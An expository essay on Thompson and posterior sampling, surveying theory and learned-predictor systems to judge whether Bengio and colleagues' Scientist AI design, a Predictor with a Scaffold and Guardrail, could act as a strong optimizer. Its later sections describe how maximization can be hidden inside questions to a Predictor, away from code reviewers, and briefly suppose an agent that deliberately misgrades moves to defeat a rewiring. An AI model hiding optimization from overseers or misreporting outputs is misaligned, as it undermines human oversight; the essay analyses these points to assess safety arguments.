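Some researchers make the posterior wider than Bayes' rule requires because this helps prove guarantees for a fixed truth, where the matching argument doesn't apply. These proofs require the sample to overestimate the best action often enough for the learner to keep trying it. A fractional posterior adds width by raising the likelihood to a power between zero and one. With a power of 1/10 and a flat prior, the learner treats 700 successes and 300 failures as if they were 70 and 30. In the earlier comparison of two arms, this would raise the chance of pulling the weaker-looking arm from less than one in a million to about 4%.

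*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) analyses this method for rewards that depend on d features of each action. With a power of 1/d, it proves an expected regret of order

$$d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\ln T,$$

which matches the best known guarantee of this kind. The Bayesian bound for linear rewards, which assumes a correct prior, is lower by a factor of √d, or ten for a hundred features. The paper also constructs problems that make the factor of d<sup>3/2</sup> unavoidable for this class of algorithms. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to a flexible class of models for unknown functions. Neither result removes the need for accurate sampling, because the learner still has to draw from the fractional posterior. For models without a convenient formula,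 finding an efficient way to do this is an open problem.

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) analyses approximate samples directly, using nonlinear models with random initialization. Let f be the true reward function, g the approximate sample, a\* the best action and a<sub>t</sub> the action that is best under g. Then

$$f(a^*)-f(a_t)\le\big[f(a^*)-g(a^*)\big]+\big[g(a_t)-f(a_t)\big].$$

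The first bracket is how much the sample underestimates the best action, and the second is how much it overestimates the chosen one. Errors about other actions don't matter as long as the learner doesn't choose them. The learner can therefore be badly wrong about most of the world and still make good decisions.

### Feedback, stability and planning

The learner also needs to see the results of its decisions. In the example with 12 pulls, Thompson sampling has an expected loss of 0.088 successes in the next round compared with knowing which arm is better. If the learner never saw another result, its posterior would stay the same and it would have this expected loss in every round. A greedy learner's expected loss would be only 0.042 per round, so exploring without feedback is worse than not exploring.

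Feedback also comes too late if an early action does permanent damage, which is why Leike and colleagues had to assume recoverability.

Most of the theorems assume that the arms' average rewards don't change. Suppose arm 1 has 700 successes in 1,000 pulls and arm 2 has 100 in 200, and then arm 1's success rate drops from 0.7 to 0.3. A learner that assumes fixed rates needs about 1,000 more pulls of arm 1 before the two arms look equally good, and it loses about 200 successes in the meantime. If arm 2's rate rose to 0.9 instead, the learner might never detect the change, because it tries that arm less than once in a million rounds. Change is less of a problem if the learner's hypotheses allow for it. Leike and colleagues' theorem covers changing environments, as long as the true pattern of change is among the learner's hypotheses.

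Finally, the learner has to find the best action under the hypothesis it draws. This is trivial with three arms, but if an agent can take 10 actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans. PSRL can work backwards from the last step when there are few enough states to list, but there are too many if a state is a description of the world in ordinary language. Even a simple hypothesis can have a best action that is practically impossible to find. For example, a short theory could describe a cipher perfectly, but finding the right 128-bit key might still mean searching through 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

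The argument for PSRL still works if the planner always finds a plan whose value in the sampled environment is within η of the best, with an extra loss of at most η per episode. Regret could then be linear, but if η is small the learner would end up acting nearly as well as possible. The theorems don't establish how small η can be for a real planner with limited computing time.

### Does Scientist AI meet these conditions?

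In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues require Scientist AI's hypotheses to include at least one correct model of the world, and they give every model a positive prior probability. They argue that this is plausible because natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. If so, Scientist AI's prior has the grain of truth that long-run guarantees depend on.

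The prior probability of the true theory matters when time is short. If the true theory takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a false one, it starts out 2<sup>1,000</sup> times less probable. In the example of the strong and weak drug, each patient provides about 1.2 bits of evidence on average, so making up the difference would take about 830 patients. Bengio and colleagues also intend the prior to be broad and neutral, but Honda and Takemura's result shows that a prior chosen for its neutrality can still lead to poor decisions.

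The sampling would be approximate. Bengio and colleagues call the exact posterior intractable. They assume, but do not prove, that the proportion of questions on which the Predictor's answers differ significantly from it shrinks to zero as training continues. The Predictor could still be overconfident about rare questions, and a Scaffold that searches for the best plan could find them. Suppose the Predictor greatly overestimates one plan in 10,000, and the Scaffold compares 100,000 plans. About ten plans will have inflated scores, and the winner will probably be one of them. The second bracket in the inequality above is then large, even though the Predictor is accurate on 99.99% of the questions. The Scaffold may correct the error if it can try the plan and record the result, but otherwise it will keep making the same mistake.

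Thompson sampling also needs one sampled hypothesis that covers all the actions. The Predictor normally reports averages over hypotheses, and the network that proposes its explanations suggests only a few statements relevant to each question. If the Scaffold drew a new set of statements for each plan, it could make the same mistake as the learner that chose the pill over the injection. It could avoid this by querying the Predictor for the probability that each plan is best, then choosing each plan with that probability. This probability matching would be Thompson sampling even though the Scaffold never received a sampled hypothesis. But the Predictor would then have to work out which plan is best, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

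For feedback, the theorems require the posterior to take account of past results, and Bengio and colleagues allow this in Scientist AI. Consequence-invariant training never rewards the Predictor for good outcomes, but Thompson sampling doesn't reward its posterior for them either. It updates the posterior on both successes and failures. Scientist AI can take account of results through later training runs, or the Scaffold can include them as context when it queries the Predictor. In the second case, the Predictor's target is the posterior given both its training data and the new results, so an accurate Predictor would update its answers within a single deployment. The next section looks at learned predictors that do this.

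Bengio and colleagues require that the mechanisms that produce future events also produced some past events. This stability requirement resembles the assumption that an arm's success rate stays fixed, but it is more flexible, since unchanging mechanisms can produce changing circumstances.

The Guardrail would limit exploration. For the bandits in Phan and colleagues' analysis, the learner becomes certain which arm is best only if it keeps trying every arm indefinitely. If the Guardrail permanently blocks an action, the system may never learn how good that action is. It could still learn which permitted action is best and choose it almost every time.

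No theorem in this literature covers the whole arrangement of an approximate Predictor, a Scaffold that plans in natural language and a Guardrail. The existing theorems show that decisions based on posterior samples can be strongly optimized, so sampling is no evidence that a system optimizes weakly. But they don't guarantee that every system that samples from a posterior will optimize, since it may lack a way to act, feedback or an adequate planner. These conditions are sufficient for low regret but not necessary, so a system that fails some of them may still optimize well. Anyone arguing that a particular Scaffold is a weak optimizer would have to measure how well it chooses actions.

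## Can a model trained only to predict drive an optimizer?

Systems that already turn a model's predictions into actions provide the closest evidence on how well Scientist AI's approximate posterior could support decisions. For each system, it matters where the reward enters and whether the training would count as consequence-invariant, meaning that it never selects a model for the real-world effects of using its outputs.

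### Predicting what an expert would do

In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) derive Thompson's rule from a problem about prediction. A designer has a list of possible environments and, for each one, an expert policy built to do well there. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, and wants the agent to behave as much like the right expert as possible. Ortega and Braun measure the difference in behaviour by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For an agent that only observes, the solution is ordinary Bayesian prediction.

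A predictor that also acts can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. In the example of the doctors, the expert for the strong-drug world always prescribes the new drug, and the expert for the weak-drug world always prescribes the old one. Suppose an agent starts with even odds, imitates an expert drawn at random, and happens to prescribe the new drug. If it counts its own prescription as evidence, it will become certain that the drug is strong before the patient has responded, because only the strong-drug expert would have prescribed it. The weak-drug hypothesis then has probability zero, and no number of failed treatments can raise it.

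Ortega and Braun's solution is to treat the agent's past actions as interventions. In the study of causes, an intervention is something that someone sets from outside, so it says nothing about the conditions that would normally have produced it. Let m be an environment, a<sub>t</sub> an action and o<sub>t</sub> the observation that follows it. The posterior is then

$$P(m\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;P(m)\prod_{t}P(o_t\mid m,\,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_t).$$

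The agent updates its posterior over environments using only the likelihoods of its observations. It then draws an environment from that posterior and does what the expert for that environment would do. Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. In the example, the odds stay even until the patient responds, and a recovery raises the probability of the strong drug to 80%.

If every expert takes the best action in its own environment, the Bayesian control rule is Thompson sampling. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) applies the rule to reinforcement learning and describes how it selects actions as probability matching. Ortega and Braun prove that, under mild assumptions, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the expert for the true environment.

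The designer uses reward only to build the experts, not in the inference. A Scaffold could use Scientist AI's Predictor in the same way, by asking it what someone who knew the truth would do. Fornasiere and colleagues would not let members of the public ask this kind of question.

A neural network can learn to make such predictions from examples. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a large collection of artificial tasks. For each task, they generated a record of actions and rewards and labelled it with the task's best action. The network learned to predict the label from the record. Its training loss was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

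The earlier example, with 7 successes in 10 pulls of arm 1 and 1 success in 2 pulls of arm 2, shows why this produces Thompson sampling. If the success rates in the training tasks were drawn from flat priors, arm 2 would be the better arm in 27.5% of the tasks with this record. The prediction with the lowest log loss is therefore 27.5%, which is the posterior probability that arm 2 is best. Sampling an action from the network's prediction selects each arm with the posterior probability that it is best, as Thompson sampling does, even though the network has never calculated a posterior over success rates.

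In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used five-armed bandits. Each arm's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and each payout had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The records contained up to 500 pulls. On 200 new bandits, they first gave the network a fixed record and took its most probable action. It chose better arms than a rule that picked the highest observed average, and did about as well as Thompson sampling with a Gaussian model. They then started the network with an empty record, sampled its actions and added each result to the record. According to Lee and colleagues, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, though its training had never rewarded exploration. They also prove that the method is equivalent to posterior sampling under certain conditions.

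The problem of treating one's own actions as evidence could arise here too. Lee and colleagues chose the actions in their bandit records at random, without regard to which arm was best. If experts who already knew the best arm had chosen the actions, the network would have learned to treat frequently chosen arms as good ones, and in use it would have treated its own choices as expert advice. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which analyses a family of such training methods, notes that the behaviour Lee and colleagues' method aims for does not depend on which algorithm collected the records. But this applies to algorithms that choose using only the history, so it would not cover records from such experts.

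### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lee and colleagues' network predicts actions, so someone has to know the best actions to label its training data. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train a model to predict only outcomes. Their main example is a website that recommends newly published articles. The model is trained on older articles to predict whether the next reader will click, given the headline and the first few readers' responses.

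The website then uses the model as follows for each new reader:

1. Copy the responses so far into a table with one row for each article and one column for each reader.
2. Fill the gaps one at a time. For each gap, the model gives the probability of a click, based on the headline and everything already in that row, including invented responses. A random draw with this probability decides what goes into the gap.
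3. Calculate the average reward in each row, and recommend the article with the highest average.
4. Record whether the reader clicks, and throw away the invented responses.

Cai and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions are correct, this procedure is Thompson sampling.

The completed row takes the place of a sampled hypothesis. Arm 2, for example, has one success and one failure, so with a flat prior the predicted chance of success on the next pull is 2/4, or 50%. If a random draw with that probability gives a success, the invented result goes into the row and the next prediction rises to 3/5. A second invented success raises it to 4/6. If the first draw is a failure, the prediction falls to 2/5 instead. Early draws thus influence later ones, and in a long row the share of successes settles at a value that differs from one completion to the next. These values follow the Beta(2,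 2) distribution, which is the posterior for arm 2, so drawing repeatedly from posterior predictive probabilities produces a posterior sample.

The method fails if the learner stops after generating one outcome for each arm. Suppose the learner already knows that the arms succeed 70% and 50% of the time. It generates one outcome for each, picks the arm with the better outcome and tosses a coin if they are equal. It will choose the worse arm 40% of the time forever, losing an average of 80 successes per thousand rounds. The learner is drawing a plausible observation instead of a plausible success rate, the mistake mentioned in the first section. Cai and colleagues cite several published papers that propose this shortcut, and in their simulations it led to linear regret. Generating many outcomes without feeding each one back into the model causes too little exploration instead of too much.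 The average outcome approaches the model's ordinary prediction, so the learner becomes greedy.

In an artificial problem with 10 actions, Cai and colleagues compared their method with a Thompson sampler given the true prior. The two had nearly the same regret, averaged over 500 runs. A UCB algorithm and Thompson sampling with a flat prior both did worse. The network had to learn the equivalent of the prior from past tasks, and evidently learned most of it.

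They also used a Microsoft dataset of about 11,000 news articles with click records. A small language model, trained together with the rest of the network, processed the headlines. They again used 10 articles per task and 500 runs. The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, but their advantage over Thompson sampling with a flat prior, which ignores headlines, was modest. On 2,280 articles not in the training data, the method's intervals for the average click rate contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals from an ensemble of 50 neural networks did so far less often.

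*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cases where the best choice depends on the reader. The model fills in the table as before, but also takes account of each reader's characteristics. A separate procedure then fits a policy, a rule for matching readers with articles, to the completed table and applies it to the current reader. The designers can choose this procedure freely and add constraints to it, such as resource limits or fairness requirements.

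Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of 500 tasks, each with 10 actions and 500 rounds. Three of the five rival methods used the same trained network. One was greedy, one took a random action 10% of the time, and one favoured actions with higher predicted rewards without always taking the best. The other two, a Thompson sampler and a UCB method, were standard algorithms that assume rewards depend linearly on the readers' features. The new method had clearly lower regret than all five in both sets. One set used real headlines, but a formula generated the clicks from the headlines' scores on two text classifiers, one of them for formality. The results therefore show that the method can learn a hidden pattern from text, but they are weaker evidence about real readers.

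### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

Cai and colleagues also bound the cost of an imperfect model. Let ℓ(p̂) be the model's expected log loss over a whole row of the table, and ℓ(p\*) the loss of a perfect model. With K actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,\big[\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big]}.$$

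The bound is an average over tasks like those in the training data. Its first term is the information bound from earlier, with every action equally likely to be the best. Its second term is the penalty for prediction errors, which depends on the same loss that training minimizes. In Scientist AI, training a Predictor to be more accurate can therefore also improve the guarantee for a Scaffold that optimizes with it, even if nobody intends this.

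The proof rules out the worst version of a feedback loop in which small errors compound because the learner avoids an action the model underrates and so never collects the data that would correct the model. The proof uses the total difference between the true and predicted distributions for the complete table. This total doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so a learner can't increase it by choosing which entries to look at. The argument requires that the order of outcomes doesn't matter and that different actions have independent outcomes.

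The mistake can still last forever, because an action that the model wrongly rules out at the start may never be tried. The penalty per round then does not shrink as T grows. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the prior is slightly wrong and the average regret stays constant.

The bound also improves on the result from Simchowitz and colleagues in some cases, such as the example of the doctors who put the odds of a strong drug at 51 to 49 instead of even. The older bound was useless there over a hundred patients. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors is about 0.0002, and under the new bound the mistake adds at most one lost recovery per hundred patients to the doctors' regret. But if their prior had given the true hypothesis a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

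This requirement is very strict for a neural network. With 10 actions and 500 rounds, the first term is 0.15 per round. To keep the penalty from exceeding this, the network's excess loss must be below 0.0046 for the whole row of 500 outcomes, or about nine millionths per outcome. A network that predicted 50.2% every time the true probability was 50% would reach this limit. The networks in the experiments were probably less accurate than that and still performed well, so the bound seems to be very loose. Zhang and colleagues, who prove a similar bound, also found that networks with lower prediction loss had lower regret in practice.

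### Language models trained on reward

Finding the best row in a table of 10 rows is easy, but some tasks have far too many options to list. There are about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences for a protein 100 amino acids long, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids.

Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, avoid this search by training a language model to generate the answer. Their method, ToSFiT, has a separate statistical model that estimates the reward of any candidate x as a mean μ<sub>x</sub> with a standard deviation σ<sub>x</sub>. The language model proposes candidates, each with some probability π<sub>x</sub>, and training adjusts these probabilities to increase the average of

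$$\mu_x+\sigma_x\sqrt{-2\ln\pi_x}.$$

The second term encourages exploration. A candidate that the language model proposes 1% of the time gets a bonus of about three standard deviations, and one that it proposes half the time gets about 1.2. Maximizing this average trains the language model to propose each candidate with roughly the probability that the candidate is the best, so sampling from the language model approximates Thompson sampling. After testing a few proposals, the researchers update the reward model and train the language model further.

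They tried ToSFiT on protein design, quantum circuits and improving answers to customers' questions. They report that it found good candidates in fewer tests than the rival methods they ran, including ordinary reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. Their regret bound grows with the difference between the language model and the ideal solution in each round, so they start from a pretrained model, which already gives sensible candidates a reasonable probability, and change it cautiously.

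Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, dispense with the separate reward model. They rely on a fact about language models trained to earn reward while staying close to an original version. If π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model and β is the strength of the pull towards it, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}.$$

The equation can also be used in reverse. Comparing a trained model with the model it was trained from gives the rewards for which the trained model would be optimal, up to a constant, so each trained model amounts to a hypothesis about the reward. POETS trains a group of models on differently weighted versions of the same data. Each version omits a random 37% or so of the responses and counts some of the others more than once. To produce a response, POETS picks one of the models at random and uses it to answer,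 which approximates drawing a reward function from the posterior and acting on it.

The pull towards the original model makes this a softened form of Thompson sampling, but it can still optimize strongly. Suppose the original model gives a certain response one time in a thousand, and this response earns one point more than the others, which all earn the same reward. If β is 0.1, the trained model will give that response about 96% of the time.

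The members share most of their parameters, so a group of 16 takes only 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than a single model. In tests on proteins, drug-like molecules and quantum circuits, repeated with 25 random seeds, the researchers report that POETS found good candidates in fewer trials than competing methods. They also prove a regret bound, but it applies to exact sampling with a Gaussian prior over rewards, so it does not directly cover the approximate sampling that POETS uses.

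Searching a large number of candidates does not always require a model trained on reward. In the workshop paper *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 61 design tasks from established experimental benchmarks, covering proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Large pretrained models turned each candidate into a list of numbers, and a smaller model learned to predict the candidate's measured properties from those numbers. Neural predictors combined with Thompson sampling consistently did better than Gaussian processes, the traditional choice for this kind of search. The overall approach also beat a language model that predicted from examples in its prompt and a generative model steered towards good designs. Testing fewer candidates at a time led to better results for the same total number of tests, presumably because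 the predictor received feedback more often.

### Where does the reward enter?

One way to find where the reward enters a system is to ask what someone would have to redo to give it a different goal. In the news example, the developers could replace the function that gives one point for a click with one that gives a point for no click. The website would then search for the least popular articles, with no change to the network. Lee and colleagues' network would need new labels and new training, and ToSFiT and POETS would need further training on the new reward.

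| System | What training teaches the model | Where the reward enters | Is the training consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Braun | Nothing, since the agent uses Bayes' rule | The experts | Does not apply |
| Lee and colleagues | To predict the best action | Training labels | Arguably, but the labels are chosen to produce good actions |
| Cai and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | To predict outcomes | Decision step | Yes, if nobody selects models by their results in use |
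| Chaudhry and colleagues | To predict measurements | Decision step | Yes, on the same condition |
| Menet and colleagues (ToSFiT) | To propose high-reward candidates | Training signal | No |
| Menet and colleagues (POETS) | To produce high-reward responses | Training signal | No |

The networks that fill in missing outcomes are the clearest match for Scientist AI's Predictor. They learn from a fixed set of past outcomes, and their loss measures only accuracy. But a website that tried two networks and kept the one that brought in more clicks would break the rule, even though neither network's training loss favoured clicks.

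The same condition applies to the scientific design tasks. A laboratory can add the results of the chosen experiments to the training data and still meet the condition. But it would violate the condition if it used a benchmark like Chaudhry and colleagues' to pick the predictor that finds the best molecules, because it would be selecting that predictor for the expected results of its use.

Lee and colleagues' network is a harder case. It learns from fixed data, and its loss depends only on how well it predicts the labels. An honest Predictor could also identify the arm with the highest average payout, since that is a fact about the bandit. But the researchers chose these labels to get a network that would select good actions. Scientist AI's safety argument assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer what happens after deployment. This training data would be hard to reconcile with that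 assumption, even if the training rule allows it.

ToSFiT and POETS clearly break the rule, since they change a model according to how well its own outputs score. They are still relevant to Scientist AI because the rule applies only to the Predictor. A Scaffold could contain a language model trained like ToSFiT's and use the Predictor to estimate the rewards.

### Learning from results without retraining

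The networks from Lee, Cai, Zhang and their colleagues do not change once they are in use. The program adds each new result to the context, the input the network reads before its next prediction, and the predictions change as a result. A rule against training on outcomes, or even a ban on all training after release, would therefore not stop these systems from getting better at their task.

The same technique could turn Scientist AI's Predictor into a Thompson sampler. The Predictor normally reports averages over hypotheses, but a Scaffold can use them to build a posterior sample. The Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the next patient will recover on the new drug, draws a random result with that probability, adds it to an imaginary record, and repeats the query with the updated record. After a few hundred queries, the record gives a cure rate that is approximately a posterior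 sample. The Scaffold does the same for the other drugs and prescribes the one with the highest sampled rate. The Predictor only computes posterior predictive probabilities, and the Scaffold adds the random draws and the preference for recovery.

With 10 options and 500 rounds, filling in the table takes up to 5,000 predictions for one decision and about 2.4 million for all 500. Cai and colleagues reduced this number by generating only 500 outcomes per option when there were many more rounds, and found that this made little difference. They also suggest training a second network to imitate the finished system's choices, which would be faster to run.

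The Scaffold would also have to describe its own actions correctly. In hospital records, doctors usually have a reason for prescribing a drug, so a prescription is some evidence that the drug suits the patient. If the Scaffold gave the Predictor a list of prescriptions without explaining that a random procedure had chosen them, the Predictor might treat them as doctors' choices. This is the mistake that Ortega and Braun identified, and it could make the system overconfident in whichever drugs it happened to try first.

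All the successful outcome predictors in these studies had other advantages that a general-purpose Predictor might lack. They learned from thousands of earlier examples of the same kind of problem. In the news experiments, the options were also few and independent, and recommending one article did not change which articles were available later. Zhang and colleagues leave problems where actions have lasting effects, such as those PSRL handles, to future research. Cai and colleagues also cite several studies in which general language models had difficulty exploring when researchers simply prompted them to choose between options. A model that predicts well may still need a decision procedure like theirs to explore well.

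## Which part of the system does the optimizing?

The developers of the news website can reverse its goal without changing the network that predicts clicks, so the goal is set outside the predictor. The predictor still contributes to the optimizing, because how well the system achieves its goal depends on the quality of the predictions. A suitably worded question can also move the search for the best action into the predictor.

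### Reversing the reward

The learner in the earlier example has seen 7 successes in 10 pulls of arm 1 and one success in 2 pulls of arm 2. If it draws success rates of 0.58 for arm 1 and 0.66 for arm 2, it pulls arm 2 when its owner wants successes and arm 1 when its owner wants failures. The data, the posterior and the two draws are the same in both cases. Over many draws from this posterior, the learner would pull arm 2 27.5% of the time if the goal is successes and 72.5% of the time if the goal is failures. The second figure is the posterior probability that arm 2 is worse.

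The two learners will later pull different arms and so collect different data, but they keep using the same prior and update rule. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" turns one learner's problem into the other's, so the regret guarantees apply to both. If the true success rates are 0.7 and 0.5, the Lai–Robbins formula implies that a good learner seeking successes pulls the worse arm about 106 times in 10,000 rounds. A good learner seeking failures pulls the better arm about 112 times and the worse arm in all the other rounds.

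The posterior still contributes. A learner that never updates and keeps drawing from its flat priors pulls each arm half the time, whatever its owner wants.

| Successes in 10,000 rounds | Learner seeks successes | Learner seeks failures |
|---|---|---|
| Updates its posterior | about 6,979 | about 5,022 |
| Never updates | about 6,000 | about 6,000 |

Reversing the reward reduces successes by almost 2,000 if the learner updates its posterior, and not at all if it doesn't. The reward determines what the learner pursues, and the learner's knowledge determines how successfully it can pursue it. A posterior sampler with no reward does not optimize, and neither does a reward maximizer that never learns.

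### Posterior sampling for other tasks

If posterior samples favour no particular goal, they should also be useful for tasks other than finding the best option. Cheng, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Bayesian Algorithm Execution via Posterior Sampling*, developed a method for such tasks, called PS-BAX. It is meant for functions that are expensive to measure, such as the height of the ground at each point on a map. The user has an algorithm that would answer their question if they could run it on the whole function, but this would take too many measurements. PS-BAX repeats four steps:

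1. Sample: draw one complete function from the posterior.
2. Run: apply the user's algorithm to the sampled function, which returns a set of points.
3. Measure: choose the point in this set where the posterior is most uncertain, and measure the real function there.
4. Update: add the measurement to the data and recalculate the posterior.

If the user's algorithm finds the highest point, the set usually contains one point, so step 3 involves no choice and the method is ordinary Thompson sampling. If the algorithm instead lists every point above 300 metres, the same procedure maps the high ground. Cheng and colleagues believe they are the first to extend posterior sampling beyond optimization.

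They tested PS-BAX on eight problems, with 30 runs of each, and compared it mainly with INFO-BAX, an earlier method that measures where the expected information gain about the algorithm's output is highest. PS-BAX did better on five of the eight problems and was competitive on the others. It was also 6 to 590 times as fast per round, because it runs the user's algorithm only once and doesn't calculate expected information gains.

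Most of these problems are still searches for high values, though. The goal was to find the maximum of a standard test function in two of them, the top few items in a list in another two (one a list of protein variants), and a small, varied set of genes to target with drugs in two more. Only the remaining two, where the goal was to find all the points above a threshold, were a different kind of task. On one of these, an artificial function, every method did about equally well. On the other, a height map of Maunga Whau, a volcano in Auckland, PS-BAX beat INFO-BAX, random measurement and an algorithm designed for this kind of task. The experiments show that the method works for a variety of searches, but the evidence that it helps with tasks other than optimization comes largely from the volcano map.

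PS-BAX also has a maximizing step, since step 3 picks the most uncertain point in the sampled set. This step selects for information, but it doesn't favor high function values over low ones. Any such preference comes from the user's algorithm.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with finitely many points and a correct prior, PS-BAX eventually finds the right set if the task meets a condition. Roughly, two functions that agree at every point in either one's answer must have the same answer. Finding a maximum and finding all the points above a threshold both meet this condition.

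They also prove that the method can fail without it. Suppose a surveyor should choose site A if the water table at a third site, C, is high, and site B if it is low. Each sampled function leads to either A or B, so the surveyor measures only those two sites. If those measurements reveal nothing about C, the probability that A is the right choice stays at 50% forever. Thompson sampling avoids this problem in a bandit because pulling the arm that might be best also shows how good it is. Posterior sampling therefore suits some purposes better than others, and it is well suited to finding the best option.

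### Thompson sampling inside GFlowNet training

Posterior sampling can also help train a sampler. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (Rector-Brooks et al., 2023) applies it to GFlowNets, the neural samplers that Bengio and colleagues have in mind for Scientist AI. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as a sequence written one bit at a time, and learns from practice runs that end with a score. It is hard to choose which runs to practise on, since more practice helps little where the network is already accurate.

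Rector-Brooks and colleagues gave the network several output layers, each acting as a slightly different policy for building objects. They trained these policies on different random selections of the practice runs so that they would disagree where the network was uncertain. For each new run, their method picks one policy at random and follows it from start to finish. PSRL similarly keeps one sampled environment for a whole episode, but their method draws a policy directly, without a separate planning step.

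On a 64 × 64 grid with many peaks in the score, this method learned the target distribution faster than the alternatives. In a second test, the network had to find hidden patterns among 2<sup>120</sup> possible bit sequences, and the method found 60% more of them than three standard training methods. It took about 15% more computing time. Both tasks were artificial, and the researchers repeated each only five times.

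The finished network in these experiments is a matcher, which generates objects in proportion to their scores and doesn't single out the best one. Thompson sampling made it more accurate. If Scientist AI's designers used the same method for their world model, the network would learn from its own practice theories, but these would be scored only on how short they are and how well they fit the data. That seems compatible with consequence-invariant training, since nobody would act on the practice theories and no real-world result would affect the score.

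### Better predictions make a stronger optimizer

A neutral predictor can still be harmful. The doctors are choosing between the old drug, which cures 50% of patients, and the new one, which is equally likely to have a cure rate of 80% or 20%. Without more information, they can expect a 50% cure rate from either drug. If they have seen one patient take the new drug, they can keep using it after a recovery and return to the old drug after a failure, which raises the expected cure rate for the next patient to 59%. If they knew the new drug's cure rate before choosing, the expected rate would be 65%.

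A poisoner who wanted as few recoveries as possible could use the same information. The expected cure rate would fall from 50% to 41% after one patient's result, and to 35% with certain knowledge. Each improvement in the posterior helps the poisoner exactly as much as it helps the doctors.

More generally, extra information can't lower the expected reward of someone who uses it correctly, since they could always ignore it. This is true of any reward, including a badly chosen one. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that accuracy and safety support each other, because the training that makes the Predictor accurate also penalizes coordinated deception. But that argument is about deception by the Predictor, and a Scaffold with a harmful goal can do more with an accurate and honest Predictor than with an inaccurate one.

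### Putting the maximization into the question

So far the maximizing step has been in an identifiable piece of code, but it can also be in the question put to the Predictor. A Scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability that arm 2 has the higher success rate, then pull arm 2 with that probability. As an earlier section explained, this is Thompson sampling, although the Scaffold never compares two success rates.

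The question still has to specify what counts as best. In the 2026 paper, every statement the Predictor assesses must be true or false, and the paper gives "Red is the best color" as an example of one that is neither. Someone would have to rephrase it, perhaps as a statement about which colour a certain person prefers. Similarly, "arm 2 is best" has to become "arm 2 has the higher success rate". The wording of the question then expresses the preference, and changing "higher" to "lower" reverses it without changing the Predictor.

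Small changes in wording can also produce different decision rules. With the data from the 12 pulls, an accurate Predictor would give these answers:

- To the question of which arm has the higher success rate, it would answer arm 2 with probability 27.5%. Drawing from this answer gives Thompson sampling.
- To the question of which arm has the higher posterior mean, it would answer arm 1 with certainty, since this follows from the prior and the data. Following this answer gives the greedy rule.
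- To the question of which arm to pull now so as to collect the most successes on average over the next hundred rounds, it would again give a definite answer, ties aside. Following it each time, with the number of remaining rounds updated, gives the optimal plan.

The method extends to decisions with far too many options to list. The agent from an earlier section has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, and so 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans. The Scaffold could number the plans and query the Predictor for the first binary digit of the best plan's number. It would draw that digit with the probability the Predictor gives, then include it as an assumption in the question about the next digit, and so on. Sixty-seven yes-or-no questions would produce a complete plan, selected with the posterior probability that it is the best. The Scaffold's code would not list, score or compare plans.

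Moving the maximization into the question means that the Predictor has to do it. This hides the maximization from anyone who reads only the Scaffold's code, but doesn't make it any easier. In principle, the design requires the Predictor to do this work. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's answers approach the correct ones for observable statements whose truth follows from the data, including statements about which plan has the highest expected reward, if the reward is precisely defined. In practice, the Predictor will often be unable to find the answer, and its probabilities should then reflect this. For example, if the best plan depends on a 128-bit key that it can't work out, it should give each bit about a 50% chance of being 1. A key drawn from these probabilities would have about a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of being correct.

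This complicates one of the arguments in the 2026 paper. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognized in behaviour that reliably produces an outcome unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. They argue that finding such an outcome requires optimization guided by some signal of how close one is, and that Predictor training provides no such signal. But a Predictor that can identify the best of 10<sup>20</sup> plans would produce this kind of outcome on request. Its own predictions about each plan could guide the search, so it wouldn't need a signal from the real world. The intention would belong to whoever wrote the question, even though the search took place in a component with no preference about the result.

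### When does a prediction become a move?

Critics of Scientist AI make a related point about its designers' contrast between a chess program, which has a goal, and an accurate classifier, which doesn't. Someone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and a program that always plays the move with the highest grade would be a chess player. The network is the same, but its outputs are now treated as moves. On this view, whether a model is an agent depends on how people describe and use it, so calling it a classifier provides little reassurance.

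Defenders of the distinction can reply that an agent's outputs depend on what will happen to them. Suppose someone secretly rewires the chess program so that it plays the move with the *lowest* grade. The classifier would give the same grades as before, and the program would lose. An agent that wanted to win and knew about the rewiring would give the best move the lowest grade. An honest Predictor should behave like the classifier, since the correct answer to a question about the world usually doesn't depend on what people do with it. (Self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception.)

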